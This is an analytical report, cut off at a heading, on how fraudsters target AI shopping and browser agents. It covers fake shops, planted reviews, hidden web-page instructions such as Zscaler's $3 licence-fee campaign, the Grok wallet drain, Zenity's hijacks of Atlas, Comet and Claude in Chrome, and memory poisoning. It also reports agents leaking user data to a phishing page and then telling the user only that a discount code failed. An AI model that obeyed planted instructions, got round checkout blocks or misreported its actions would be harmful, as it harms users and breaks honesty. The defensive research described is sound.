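A bank may be the last organisation able to stop a payment to a scammer. Banks commonly use a payee check, which compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. British banks introduced it in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. It works best when a criminal poses as a known company and supplies new account details, as in many business email compromise cases. It does little against a romance-baiting scam in which the victim first moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, because the name will match.

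Banks can also delay a payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A delay gives the customer time to talk to someone else, which should help most against scams that depend on panic. It should help less when a victim has been chatting with a supposed partner for two months, because the victim can wait three more days and the scammer can suggest what to tell the bank. Delays also hold up legitimate payments, and since fraud is a tiny share of all payments, banks face the same false-alarm problem as email filters.

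Banks use software that looks for unusual payments, and researchers have tried adding language models to it. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews this work and finds the evidence uneven. Most systems use a language model to support an existing process, for example by adding information about how accounts are connected, and only some let it help decide whether a payment is fraudulent. The review does not establish whether the gains last once criminals adapt. Banks also see little of the conversation that led to a payment, which is where a language model would be most useful.

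A phone is better placed to analyse the conversation, and some phones can now listen for signs of a scam during a call and warn the user without sending the audio elsewhere. Published tests of language models for this purpose have not been encouraging so far. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* cites research that found that models were trained on unrepresentative data, missed many scams and invented details. It also cites work by Chang and colleagues in which small changes to scam messages made models misclassify far more of them. A missed scam call could do extra harm if the user assumes that no warning means the call is safe.

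Phone companies have also tried wasting scammers' time. In November 2024 the British company O2 introduced Daisy, an AI voice that plays a chatty elderly woman, and said it had kept some fraudsters on the line for 40 minutes. At $2.25 an hour, the world average wage used earlier, a call that long costs a scam operation about $1.50 in labour and occupies one worker. The tactic relies on the scammer being human. Squire's 1,200 text conversations cost at most $18 for both sides, or 1.5 cents each. Voice calls cost more, but an AI scammer that can hold many at once loses very little when one of them is with Daisy.

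## Fake shops and misleading sales text

A scam warning or a payee check gives a person the chance to reconsider a payment. When a purchasing agent does the shopping, that person may see only the final basket, so a criminal can try to mislead the agent instead. The simplest way is to give the agent false information about sellers or prices, which it then uses to carry out its user's request. A fake shop (a website that poses as a real retailer to take money or card details) can do this with just a copied logo and an invented discount.

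Researchers at Google DeepMind call this "semantic manipulation" and treat it separately from commands hidden in a page's code, according to PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell*. Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a counterfeit merchant looks legitimate, passes automated checks, charges far less than its rivals, and reuses the card details that the agent enters. Visa has a commercial interest in this scenario because it sells protection against such fraud. A payment token would stop the shop from reusing the card, but the shop would still keep the money from the first purchase.

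### What an agent sees and who can fake it

| Signal | Who normally controls it | How hard it is to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Search rank | The search service | Moderate: fraudsters write pages to rank well or buy advertisements |
| Price | The shop | Trivial |
| Ratings and reviews | Customers, through the shop or a review site | Trivial on the fraudster's own site, harder on someone else's |
| Page wording and pictures | The shop | Trivial: fraudsters copy them from the real retailer |
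| Badges such as "Overall Pick" | The marketplace | Trivial on the fraudster's own site, hard on a large marketplace |
| Web address | Whoever registered it | A similar address is easy to get, the real one is not |

Low prices are probably a fake shop's biggest advantage. An honest retailer can't sell below cost for long, but a shop that never delivers has no goods to pay for and can undercut everyone. An agent told to find the lowest price will therefore tend to favour fake shops unless it treats a very low price as a warning.

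Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines blocked 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate rankings. But techniques designed for AI search doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers.

Checking a second source helps only if that source is accurate. The marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it an official FAQ, and published a false article about it on the blogging site Medium. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all repeated the article's false details instead of the official ones, according to Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*.

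### How often chatbots recommend fake shops

CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported that AI agents often can't tell fake shops from real ones. The story relied mainly on two pieces of research, neither of which measured purchases by agents. The data company Spokeo counted 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). The brand-protection company Podqi asked chatbots where to shop.

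*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers about 151 brands in September 2026. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. These sites included fake shops, suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned web addresses. Of the answers in which they appeared, 9% mentioned the site only to warn against it and 57% recommended it, so about one in 20 of all answers recommended a risky site.

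CBS reported a higher figure, more than 18% of answers, apparently because it also counted invalid websites. That is a reasonable measure of how often chatbots get a shop's address wrong, but many of those errors would waste only a minute of the shopper's time.

Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional shops, at 16%. Chatbots sometimes invented a regional site for a brand that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated website the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Answers about well-known brands had about half as many risky links as answers about small ones, presumably because the real addresses of famous retailers appear many times in a model's training data. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, so these percentages are unlikely to stay accurate for long.

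Netcraft found a much lower rate in June 2026. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers, and 1.7% of 2,905 answers (about 49) contained a malicious link. This result is compatible with Podqi's because Netcraft counted only malicious links and asked about big brands. One assistant recommended a fake Kohl's shop when asked about the retailer's official website. The malicious links led to sites that criminals already controlled, whereas the main problem in Netcraft's 2025 research was addresses that models made up and that a criminal would first have had to register.

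Both companies sell services to brands that criminals imitate, but there is outside evidence too. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results linked to clones of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. The clones took orders, delivered nothing and stole card details, according to TechSpot. They offered discounts of up to 80% (Shah, 2026, *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*). F-Secure also found that ChatGPT gave out fraudulent airline customer-service numbers during a winter storm that caused over 5,000 flight cancellations, according to Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade*.

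Many people could see such answers. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). However, shoppers who use AI don't necessarily let it pay for them, and those who follow a link themselves may still notice that the address is wrong.

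### From a bad recommendation to a purchase

ChatGPT has also passed on a fake shop's sales pitch. In *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam*, Squire describes an advertisement for a sheep-patterned sweater from an elderly artisan who was supposedly retiring. The shop belonged to a known network that ships overpriced junk or nothing at all. Squire described the sweater to ChatGPT's Shopping Research feature, days after OpenAI launched it in November 2025. ChatGPT found the shop, repeated that the price had dropped from $199 to $59.99 in a "70% OFF RETIREMENT SALE", and added that only six were left. But it also mentioned some negative reviews and suggested paying by credit card.

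Squire gave ChatGPT part of the shop's name, so this trial doesn't show that ChatGPT would have picked the shop from a general request for a sweater. It was also a single trial, and another attempt might have gone differently. When the marketing agency Fractl asked AI models the same question twice, roughly half of the recommended brands changed, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026). More worryingly, ChatGPT had found the bad reviews and still presented the sale as real.

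In August 2025 the security company Guardio had already shown that an agent could complete such a purchase. Its researchers built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card details and placed the order without asking, while in others it stopped or left the checkout to the user. Guardio did not publish a success rate. The researchers put Comet on the fake site themselves, so they tested whether it would notice the fraud but not whether it would find the shop on its own.

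*AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes the largest test of purchases. Nine AI models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times in total and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Only Claude Opus never bought it. If each model did an equal share of the shopping, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, though a less obvious fake would be a harder test.

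### What sways an agent's choice

Controlled experiments can show which signals a fraudster would gain most from faking. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES and had three models choose one of eight products on a page. They randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, and recorded between 3,756 and 3,953 choices per model.

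They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which every product has a score *U* and

chance of choosing product *j* = exp(*U*<sub>*j*</sub>) / sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products

Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score. If a change adds *b* to the score of a product that had a chance *p* of being chosen, its new chance is

*p* × exp(*b*) / (1 − *p* + *p* × exp(*b*))

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by exp(1.897), or about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen therefore rises to 0.67 / (0.9 + 0.67), or about 43%. The table shows the same calculation for several changes, each starting from 10%. Allouah and colleagues published the figures for the badge, the label and the rating, and the others follow from their estimates.

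| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 20% lower | 13.8% | 13.7% | 15.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Last three changes together | 25.8% | 37.9% | 30.5% |

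A dishonest seller could fake the last three changes on its own website at almost no cost. Together they make these agents roughly three to four times as likely to buy, and none of them looks suspicious. The experiment made only moderate changes to genuine Amazon listings, so it can't show how the agents would react to an 80% discount.

Claims that only a few items were left had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to buy. The agents were also less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, so a fraudster who buys an advertisement gains from the better position but loses a little because of the label.

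User instructions to ignore position made little difference. Adding an instruction to put price first weakened the influence of the "Overall Pick" badge, but it made the agents more sensitive to price, which is the easiest signal for a fake shop to exploit.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers and their colleagues, tested whether lies in sales text mislead AI agents. The agents shopped for restaurant meals and contractors' services from businesses that were also AI agents. One business put false claims in its description, such as invented awards, made-up reviews or warnings of food poisoning at its competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the false claims. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to mislead. Fake awards and reviews alone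 won the business extra payments from the two open models.

Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. Even in its best result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. These percentages come from very few purchases. Each condition had five runs, and 60% and 13.3% would fit 9 and 2 purchases out of 15. If the offers were identical, as the businesses were in a related test of search order, choosing the first one also left the customer no worse off.

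Accepting an early offer can leave customers worse off when offers differ. Bansal and colleagues measured customer benefit as the value of an order minus the price paid, and gave an order no value if it missed any requirement. When they raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, this benefit fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them. A fake shop can easily make the first offer because it has no stock to check or delivery to arrange.

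All the models in these two experiments are now old, and a model's behavior can change suddenly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top. The size of any one effect is therefore a poor guide to current models. The broader weakness evidently remains, since many of the nine models in Manic's test bought the fake deal.

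### Persuasion, deceptive advertising and fraud

Sellers have always tried to influence buyers, and most of the sales tactics that work on AI agents are legal. To identify a scam, it helps to ask whether the seller's claims are true and whether the seller intends to deliver.

Allouah and colleagues tested persuasion by having a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI buyers, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no detectable effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. The customer got a real product with an accurate description, though perhaps not the one that suited them best.

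A restaurant that serves real food but falsely claims to be in the Michelin Guide, as one did in Magentic Marketplace, is advertising deceptively. American law generally treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase, even if the seller didn't mean to mislead. It is less clear how that test applies when only software reads the advertisement.

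The clones of Russell & Bromley are fraudulent because their operators took payment for goods they never intended to send. The sweater shop is harder to classify, because if it sends every customer a cheap sweater, its owners may claim they only exaggerated, and buyers will find it harder to prove fraud.

An agent can't observe a seller's intentions, and all three can look the same on the page. But it can check some facts, such as whether the Michelin Guide lists the restaurant or whether the web address belongs to the retailer. Training agents to resist all sales language would be a poor substitute for these checks, because honest shops use it too.

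### Whether people would do better

People fall for fake shops too. In 2024 the German security company SRLabs described a network called BogusBazaar, which had run fake shops on more than 75,000 web addresses and taken orders from over 850,000 people.

None of the experiments above shows whether agents do worse than that. Allouah and colleagues did not test people in their mock shop, but they note that the agents' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers, and that people also favour products that are endorsed or near the top of the page. Bansal and colleagues compared their agents with fixed rules, such as always buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, not with people. Podqi measured chatbots' answers, and Manic's 37% is a rate for models alone. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same mix of real and fake shops, with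 the same time and money at stake.

Agents could be safer than people in some ways and more exposed in others. An agent can check the web address on every purchase, a task people find boring, and the agents in ACES ignored the claims of scarcity that shops use to hurry people. But agents that use the same model share its weaknesses, whereas people's weaknesses vary. A fraudster who finds a combination of price and wording that works on one popular agent could use it against all of that agent's users until the developer changes the model.

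## Hidden instructions in the pages an agent reads

Indirect prompt injection uses text planted in a web page to change what an agent is trying to do. This differs from a fake shop, which misleads the agent about prices or sellers while it is still trying to do what its user asked. The planted text may direct the agent to pay a fee, send goods to another address or enter the user's personal details in a form. Attackers have put such text on live websites, and it has worked on some agents in tests, but there is very little evidence that anyone has made money from these websites.

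### From planted text to a payment

Planted text leads to a fraudulent payment only if five conditions hold in the same task.

| Condition | What the fraudster does | What would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds the page | Gets the page to rank well in searches, or posts the text on a site that agents already visit | The agent visits only approved sites, and nobody has planted text there |
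| The agent reads the planted text | Puts it where the agent's software will pick it up | The software removes the text before the model reads it |
| The agent treats the text as part of its task | Makes the request look like a normal step | The model recognises that the user never asked for this |
| The agent can pay | Targets agents that have a card, a wallet or a logged-in account | The agent has no means of payment |
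| No check stops the payment | Keeps the sum small and the reason plausible | The user, the bank or a spending rule blocks it |

The chance that a single task ends in a fraudulent payment is therefore

*P* = *f* × *r* × *t* × *m* × *u*

where *f* is the chance that the agent finds the page, *r* that it reads the planted text, *t* that it treats the text as part of its task, *m* that it has the means to pay, and *u* that the payment goes unchecked. Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If any one of them is zero, *P* is zero, however high the others are.

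The chance of a fraudulent payment shrinks at each step, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 1% of tasks lead to a page with planted text, the model reads the text in 80% of those cases, and it follows the text 10% of the time. Half of the agents that follow it can make payments, and a quarter of their payments go unchecked. One task in 10,000 would then end in a fraudulent payment. At $3 per payment, a million tasks would bring the fraudster $300.

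Removing an agent's means to pay is the most dependable way to prevent planted text from causing a fraudulent purchase, because it works whatever the model decides, though the agent can then only recommend purchases. Relying on the model to ignore planted text lets the agent keep buying things, but developers don't expect that to work every time. OpenAI calls prompt injection an open challenge for agent security, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it isn't the kind of problem a company solves once.

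### A test with a planted review

In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala describes a test at F-Secure. Kankaala built a mock marketplace modelled on Amazon and eBay, and a purchasing agent that ran on Claude Haiku, a cheap and by then outdated model. The agent's memory held the user's payment and delivery details, birth date and the last four digits of their Social Security number. Its task was to find the cheapest spring coat with good reviews and buy it without asking.

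A planted review of one product mentioned a discount code available on another website. Kankaala had also built that website, a phishing page that asked for the visitor's name, date of birth and Social Security number.

In 12 of 100 runs, the agent opened the phishing page and submitted the details. The attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted) was therefore 12%. With 100 runs, the true rate could be from about 7% to 20%. In the other 88 runs, the agent ignored the offer or made up its own discount code.

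The agent almost never told the user that it had given personal details to another website. It typically reported only that the discount code could not be found or did not work. Asking the user to approve the payment would not have protected their data, because the agent had already shared it and the basket would have shown an ordinary coat at a normal price.

The planted review could have fooled a person too, because it read like a tip from another shopper and fitted the user's goal of finding the best deal. Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, the best-known form of prompt injection, did not seem to work on Haiku. To resist the review, the agent mainly had to recognize that no honest shop needs a Social Security number in return for a coupon, rather than spot a command.

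Kankaala deliberately made the agent weak, giving it vague standing instructions and an old model, on the theory that companies will choose cheap models. Some probably will, but the 12% figure is not an estimate for the leading products. The agent also had the user's card details, but the phishing page never asked for them, so the test does not show how often the agent would have entered them. Guardio's test with a fake Walmart shop suggests that it might have, because Comet filled in saved card details there in some runs.

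### A false licence fee for coding agents

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two campaigns by real attackers. One, according to Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, targeted agents that write software. The attackers made a website that looked like the documentation for a software library, a package of ready-made code that programmers add to their own. They tuned the site to rank highly in searches for the library or for help installing it.

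The attack was meant to work as follows:

1. A developer asks an agent to fix a problem in some code.
2. The agent searches for help and opens the fake documentation.
3. It reads that an error will go away only after the purchase of a $3 licence key. This claim appears both in text that visitors can't see and in the summary that websites provide for search engines.
4. The agent pays by card or sends a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether.
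5. After a cryptocurrency payment, the website generates a fake key, so the purchase appears to have worked.

Paying for a licence is normal in software development, so the request looks like a step in the task, as the discount code did in Kankaala's test. The website also showed the fee to human visitors. A developer whose agent asked permission to spend $3 on a licence might well have agreed, so human approval is a weaker check here than it would be for a $500 television.

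Zscaler linked the website to ten code repositories on GitHub, each of which led to a similar website. Some of these sites asked for payments to settle a copyright dispute or download a market analysis, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, told the magazine that the attackers may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

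Zscaler then built its own agent with tools for browsing and paying, and ran it on the website with 26 models. The payments took place in a closed test environment with no real money, and Zscaler set no spending limit. Four models, all now old, paid: Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision from Meta, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

The missing spending limit probably made little difference, since a $3 payment would fall under almost any limit that still let an agent do useful shopping. A rule requiring approval for every payment would have mattered more, and Banker recommends one.

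Zscaler does not give the number of attempts per model, which makes the result hard to interpret and hard for developers to use when choosing a model. The planted review worked on Kankaala's agent in only 12% of runs. If all 26 models had the same 12% chance of paying, a single attempt with each would produce about three payments on average, and four or more would not be unusual. The result could therefore mean that four models are vulnerable and 22 are safe, or that most would pay occasionally.

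It is also unclear how much the hidden text contributed. The visible page demanded the same fee, and Zscaler reports no comparison with a version without the hidden text. Some of the four models might have paid simply because they believed the documentation.

### A copy of a cryptocurrency site

The attackers in the other campaign copied DeBank, a website where people track their cryptocurrency. They registered a similar address and filled the page with terms that DeBank's users search for. Hidden text instructed language models to treat the copy as the official site and rank it first, citing invented security credentials and a high trust score. The page also named the real DeBank address as its publisher.

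If an agent accepted the copy as genuine, the likely victim would be a user who followed the agent's recommendation and logged in. An agent that saved the false address could also repeat it in later tasks. The copy contained no request for agents to send money.

Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the agent which websites it could trust for DeBank, again with 26 models.

| What the agent had to go on | Models that accepted the copy |
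|---|---|
| The copy and the genuine site | None |
| The copy and other web pages, but not the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| The copy alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Zscaler adds these up to 2 of 26 models, though only one failed in each situation. It concludes that having the genuine site for comparison helps, but the difference between none and one out of 26 is far too small to show that. The conclusion still makes sense, because an agent that sees two sites presented as DeBank has a reason to check the addresses.

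The failures also look partly random. GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when it had other sources but rejected it when it had none, the opposite of what we would expect if more information helped. Repeating each test many times would show whether these two models have a real weakness or failed by chance.

### Whether any agent has really paid

Nobody has published a confirmed case of an agent paying the false licence fee. Zscaler found that the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the website asked for. Zscaler suspects that the attackers had used the same wallet in earlier frauds.

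However, the OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry on the two campaigns, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, which describes them as "resulting in financial losses". The entry is labelled as AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Zscaler wrote that its tests had demonstrated "measurable real-world impact", although the agents in them spent no real money. The AI that wrote the entry may have mistaken these test payments for real ones.

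Zscaler's account is the better evidence, since it is first-hand and the entry appears to rely on it. Anyone can look up the payments to a cryptocurrency wallet, so the lack of matching payments is a fairly good sign that no agent had paid that way by the time Zscaler checked. But the website also took cards, and only the attackers and their payment processor can see those payments. People who lost $3 might never notice, or would have little reason to report it.

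One large loss in 2026 did involve an agent that followed a stranger's instructions. In May an attacker used a coded post on the social network X to get Grok, xAI's chatbot, and a payment agent called Bankrbot to send 3 billion tokens of a minor cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. That entry is AI-generated too, but this time there is confirmation from the founder of Bankr, the service behind the wallet, who said that the wallet had no administrator at xAI and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely. About 80% of the money was later returned, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

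The attacker did not have to wait for an agent to find a web page, because Grok reads and answers posts on X. The wallet held plenty of money, and no person had to approve the transfer. But BeInCrypto reports that unlocking the agent's transfer tools took a gifted NFT, a kind of digital collectible, as well as the coded reply. Withholding an agent's ability to pay is therefore a dependable safeguard only if an outsider can't restore that ability. Few purchasing agents are that exposed. ChatGPT Wallet, for example, asks the user to approve each purchase.

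### How common planted instructions are

Several teams have searched live websites for planted instructions. In the largest search, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. They confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Including two smaller sources, they found 15,387 instructions, 95% of which came from 54 templates.

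Most of these instructions were unrelated to fraud. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. In the archive, 81% came from the website's own operator and under 2% from users in places such as comment sections.

Google searched the same public archive and found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote a business. Instructions it classed as malicious increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google also found little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods security researchers published in 2025.

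Two security companies looked specifically for harmful examples. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes 12 cases from live websites, four of which sought money:

- a subscription to a paid plan
- a donation
- a pair of running shoes for $45
- a transfer of $5,000

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's survey for the security company Forcepoint, includes two financial cases. One is another donation, and the other is the $5,000 transfer that Unit 42 had found. The running-shoe website also appears on Zscaler's list of sites linked to the false licence fee. Counting each overlap once, the three companies found about 14 cases that sought money, ten of which trace back to one group of repositories.

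Payment fraud also makes up a smaller share of Unit 42's wider data than of its 12 examples. Four of the 12 sought money, but the three most common aims in the wider data were to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroy data (14.2%) and get past AI content checks (9.5%). Unauthorised payments were not in the top three, so they accounted for at most 9.5%.

Some of the payment cases may not be serious attempts. Sewani argues the $5,000 instruction was ready for use because it specified the amount, the link and each step. But those details take a minute to write, and very few agents could send $5,000 without approval. The small fees Zscaler found look more like the work of someone who had thought about how agents pay.

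In December 2025, Unit 42 also reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. The page contained planted text with 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. If that worked, the ad would reach human shoppers, and the fraud could proceed without any purchasing agent. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attempt succeeded against a working ad reviewer.

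### How often models follow what they find

Khodayari and colleagues tested the instructions they had collected on 13 models in 5,200 trials. The models had to summarise a web page, which the researchers presented in four ways. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed planted instructions most often, at a rate of 8%. When the software kept the page's structure, which shows the model what is a heading, a comment or body text, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

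Whether hidden instructions affect an agent can depend on how its software prepares a page, as well as on the choice of model. Converting a page to plain text is convenient and takes little computation, but it can mix text that no visitor would see with the product description.

These low rates probably understate the danger from a careful fraudster. Khodayari and colleagues found their examples by searching for typical phrases, and 99% of the instructions directly tried to override the model's task. Such a search would probably have missed Kankaala's review, which read like a shopper's tip. The large surveys can count crude commands, which models mostly ignore, but they are poor at finding requests that fit the task, which are more likely to work.

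One page in 124,000 is also a poor guide to how often an agent will encounter planted text, because agents do not pick pages at random. In both campaigns that Zscaler reported, the attackers tried to get their pages to the top of particular searches. A single page that ranks first for a popular product could reach more agents than thousands of obscure pages. The archive also leaves out most social media, where the Grok attack took place.

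### Hijacked browsers, passwords and orders

An agent can sometimes spend money without its own card or wallet. Several companies now offer browsers with a built-in agent that can use any website where the user is already logged in. If a shop has saved the user's card, the agent may be able to order with it.

Researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated a fraudulent order in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the hijacked agent filled the victim's Amazon cart and replaced the delivery address with the attacker's. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from completing the checkout, so the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order on the victim's card. Zenity reported this to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report, according to SecurityWeek.

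OpenAI's restriction stopped Atlas from pressing the final button, but not from getting another assistant to buy the goods. A check by the shop or the bank would be harder to avoid, because the order has to go through them whichever assistant places it. Amazon could, for example, ask the account holder to use a separate device to confirm any order to a new address.

In another demonstration, Atlas read the victim's WhatsApp contacts and sent phishing messages to all of them. As in lateral phishing, the messages came from an account the recipients knew.

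Stolen passwords can lead to much larger losses than one order. Zenity (2026) disclosed in March that a malicious calendar invitation could hijack Perplexity's browser, Comet, when a user asked it to accept the meeting. The hijacked agent could then take passwords from the victim's account with 1Password, a password manager, or take over the account entirely. The agent used the unlocked 1Password browser extension as the owner would, without exploiting a flaw in 1Password itself.

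Both companies responded. Perplexity now blocks Comet by default from opening files on the user's computer, though it had to issue a second fix in February 2026 after Zenity got around the first. But users have to turn on the settings that keep Comet away from sensitive websites or make 1Password ask before it fills in a password, according to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*. A second login step would have prevented the takeover of the whole account, but not the theft of individual passwords.

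Zenity also hijacked Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, with a single email. When the user asked for a summary of their inbox, the agent copied their Gmail, shared their Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

These demonstrations by researchers show how much damage a successful attack could do, but Zenity's overview gives no success rates. A fraudster who can send invitations or emails to thousands of people may not need a high rate, especially if one success brings a whole set of passwords instead of $3.

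## Poisoned memory, tools and reference sources

A hidden instruction on a web page normally affects an agent only during the task in which it reads that page. Poisoning lasts longer because the attacker plants false or malicious content in something the agent keeps or relies on, and it takes effect later, when the user has asked for something ordinary. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely stating that the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent that saves this preference could forward every later invoice, whereas an agent without memory might forward only one.

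### Four places for poisoned content

| Place | What the attacker gets into it | When the agent reads it | Possible harm | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | A false preference, fact or record of a past task | At the start of each session, or when a request resembles the entry | Biased purchases, payments to the wrong account | Real companies have tried to plant recommendations; thefts only in tests |
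| Document store | A false document, such as a supplier list | When a search of the store returns it | Wrong answers, and actions based on them | Tests |
| Tool descriptions | Instructions in the text that explains a tool to the model | Whenever the tool is connected, even if the agent never uses it | Stolen files, altered actions | Tests |
| Add-ons and configuration files | Harmful instructions or program code | When the agent loads the add-on or opens the project | Stolen passwords and cryptocurrency wallets | More than a thousand malicious add-ons in public use; planted configuration files only in demonstrations |

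A document store is a collection of files that software searches for passages to add to the model's input. Few shoppers have one, but a company's purchasing agent might well look up approved suppliers this way. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) cites AgentPoison, a method that makes a search more likely to return the malicious entry. It also cites a defence, RobustRAG, which combines evidence from several documents so that a single false one carries less weight. This defence helps in some cases, but presumably not when the attacker has planted most of the documents the search returns.

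In all four places, the user sees only their own request and a normal-looking result. The false content arrived earlier, or in text that users rarely read. A stored note can also influence the agent more than a web page, because the agent treats the note as existing knowledge.

### A preferred supplier that nobody chose

Suppose an office manager has an agent that remembers preferences and can order supplies.

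| Day | What happens | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager asks for a summary of an article about office costs. Text on the page leads the agent to save a note that the office's preferred paper supplier is "Larkfield Paper". | A good summary |
| 36 | The manager asks for 20 boxes of printer paper. The software finds the note because it concerns paper, and the agent goes to Larkfield first. | Nothing yet |
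| 36 | The agent buys the paper at $46 a box, although another shop charges $38. | An order for 20 boxes from a real shop, for $920 |

The office overpays by $160, and will overpay again on every similar order. The manager would probably approve the basket if asked, because the goods are right and the price is plausible. The paper arrives, so the office sees no reason to complain. If Larkfield were a fake shop, the office would lose the whole $920, but the manager would find out when the paper didn't arrive.

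### Companies that plant recommendations

Companies already try to plant such notes. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different examples from 31 companies in links sent by email. The links typically sit behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Ready-made tools let almost any website add such a button.

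All 31 were real businesses, not scammers. In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security expert Schneier (2026) expects the practice to become big business and compares it to search-engine optimisation, in which companies design pages to rank well. A scammer could use the same kind of button to promote a fake shop. One of the 50 examples already promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site.

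Microsoft counted attempts but not how many of them altered an assistant's memory or led to a purchase. It found that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported attacks on its own Copilot no longer worked.

### False memories in cryptocurrency agents

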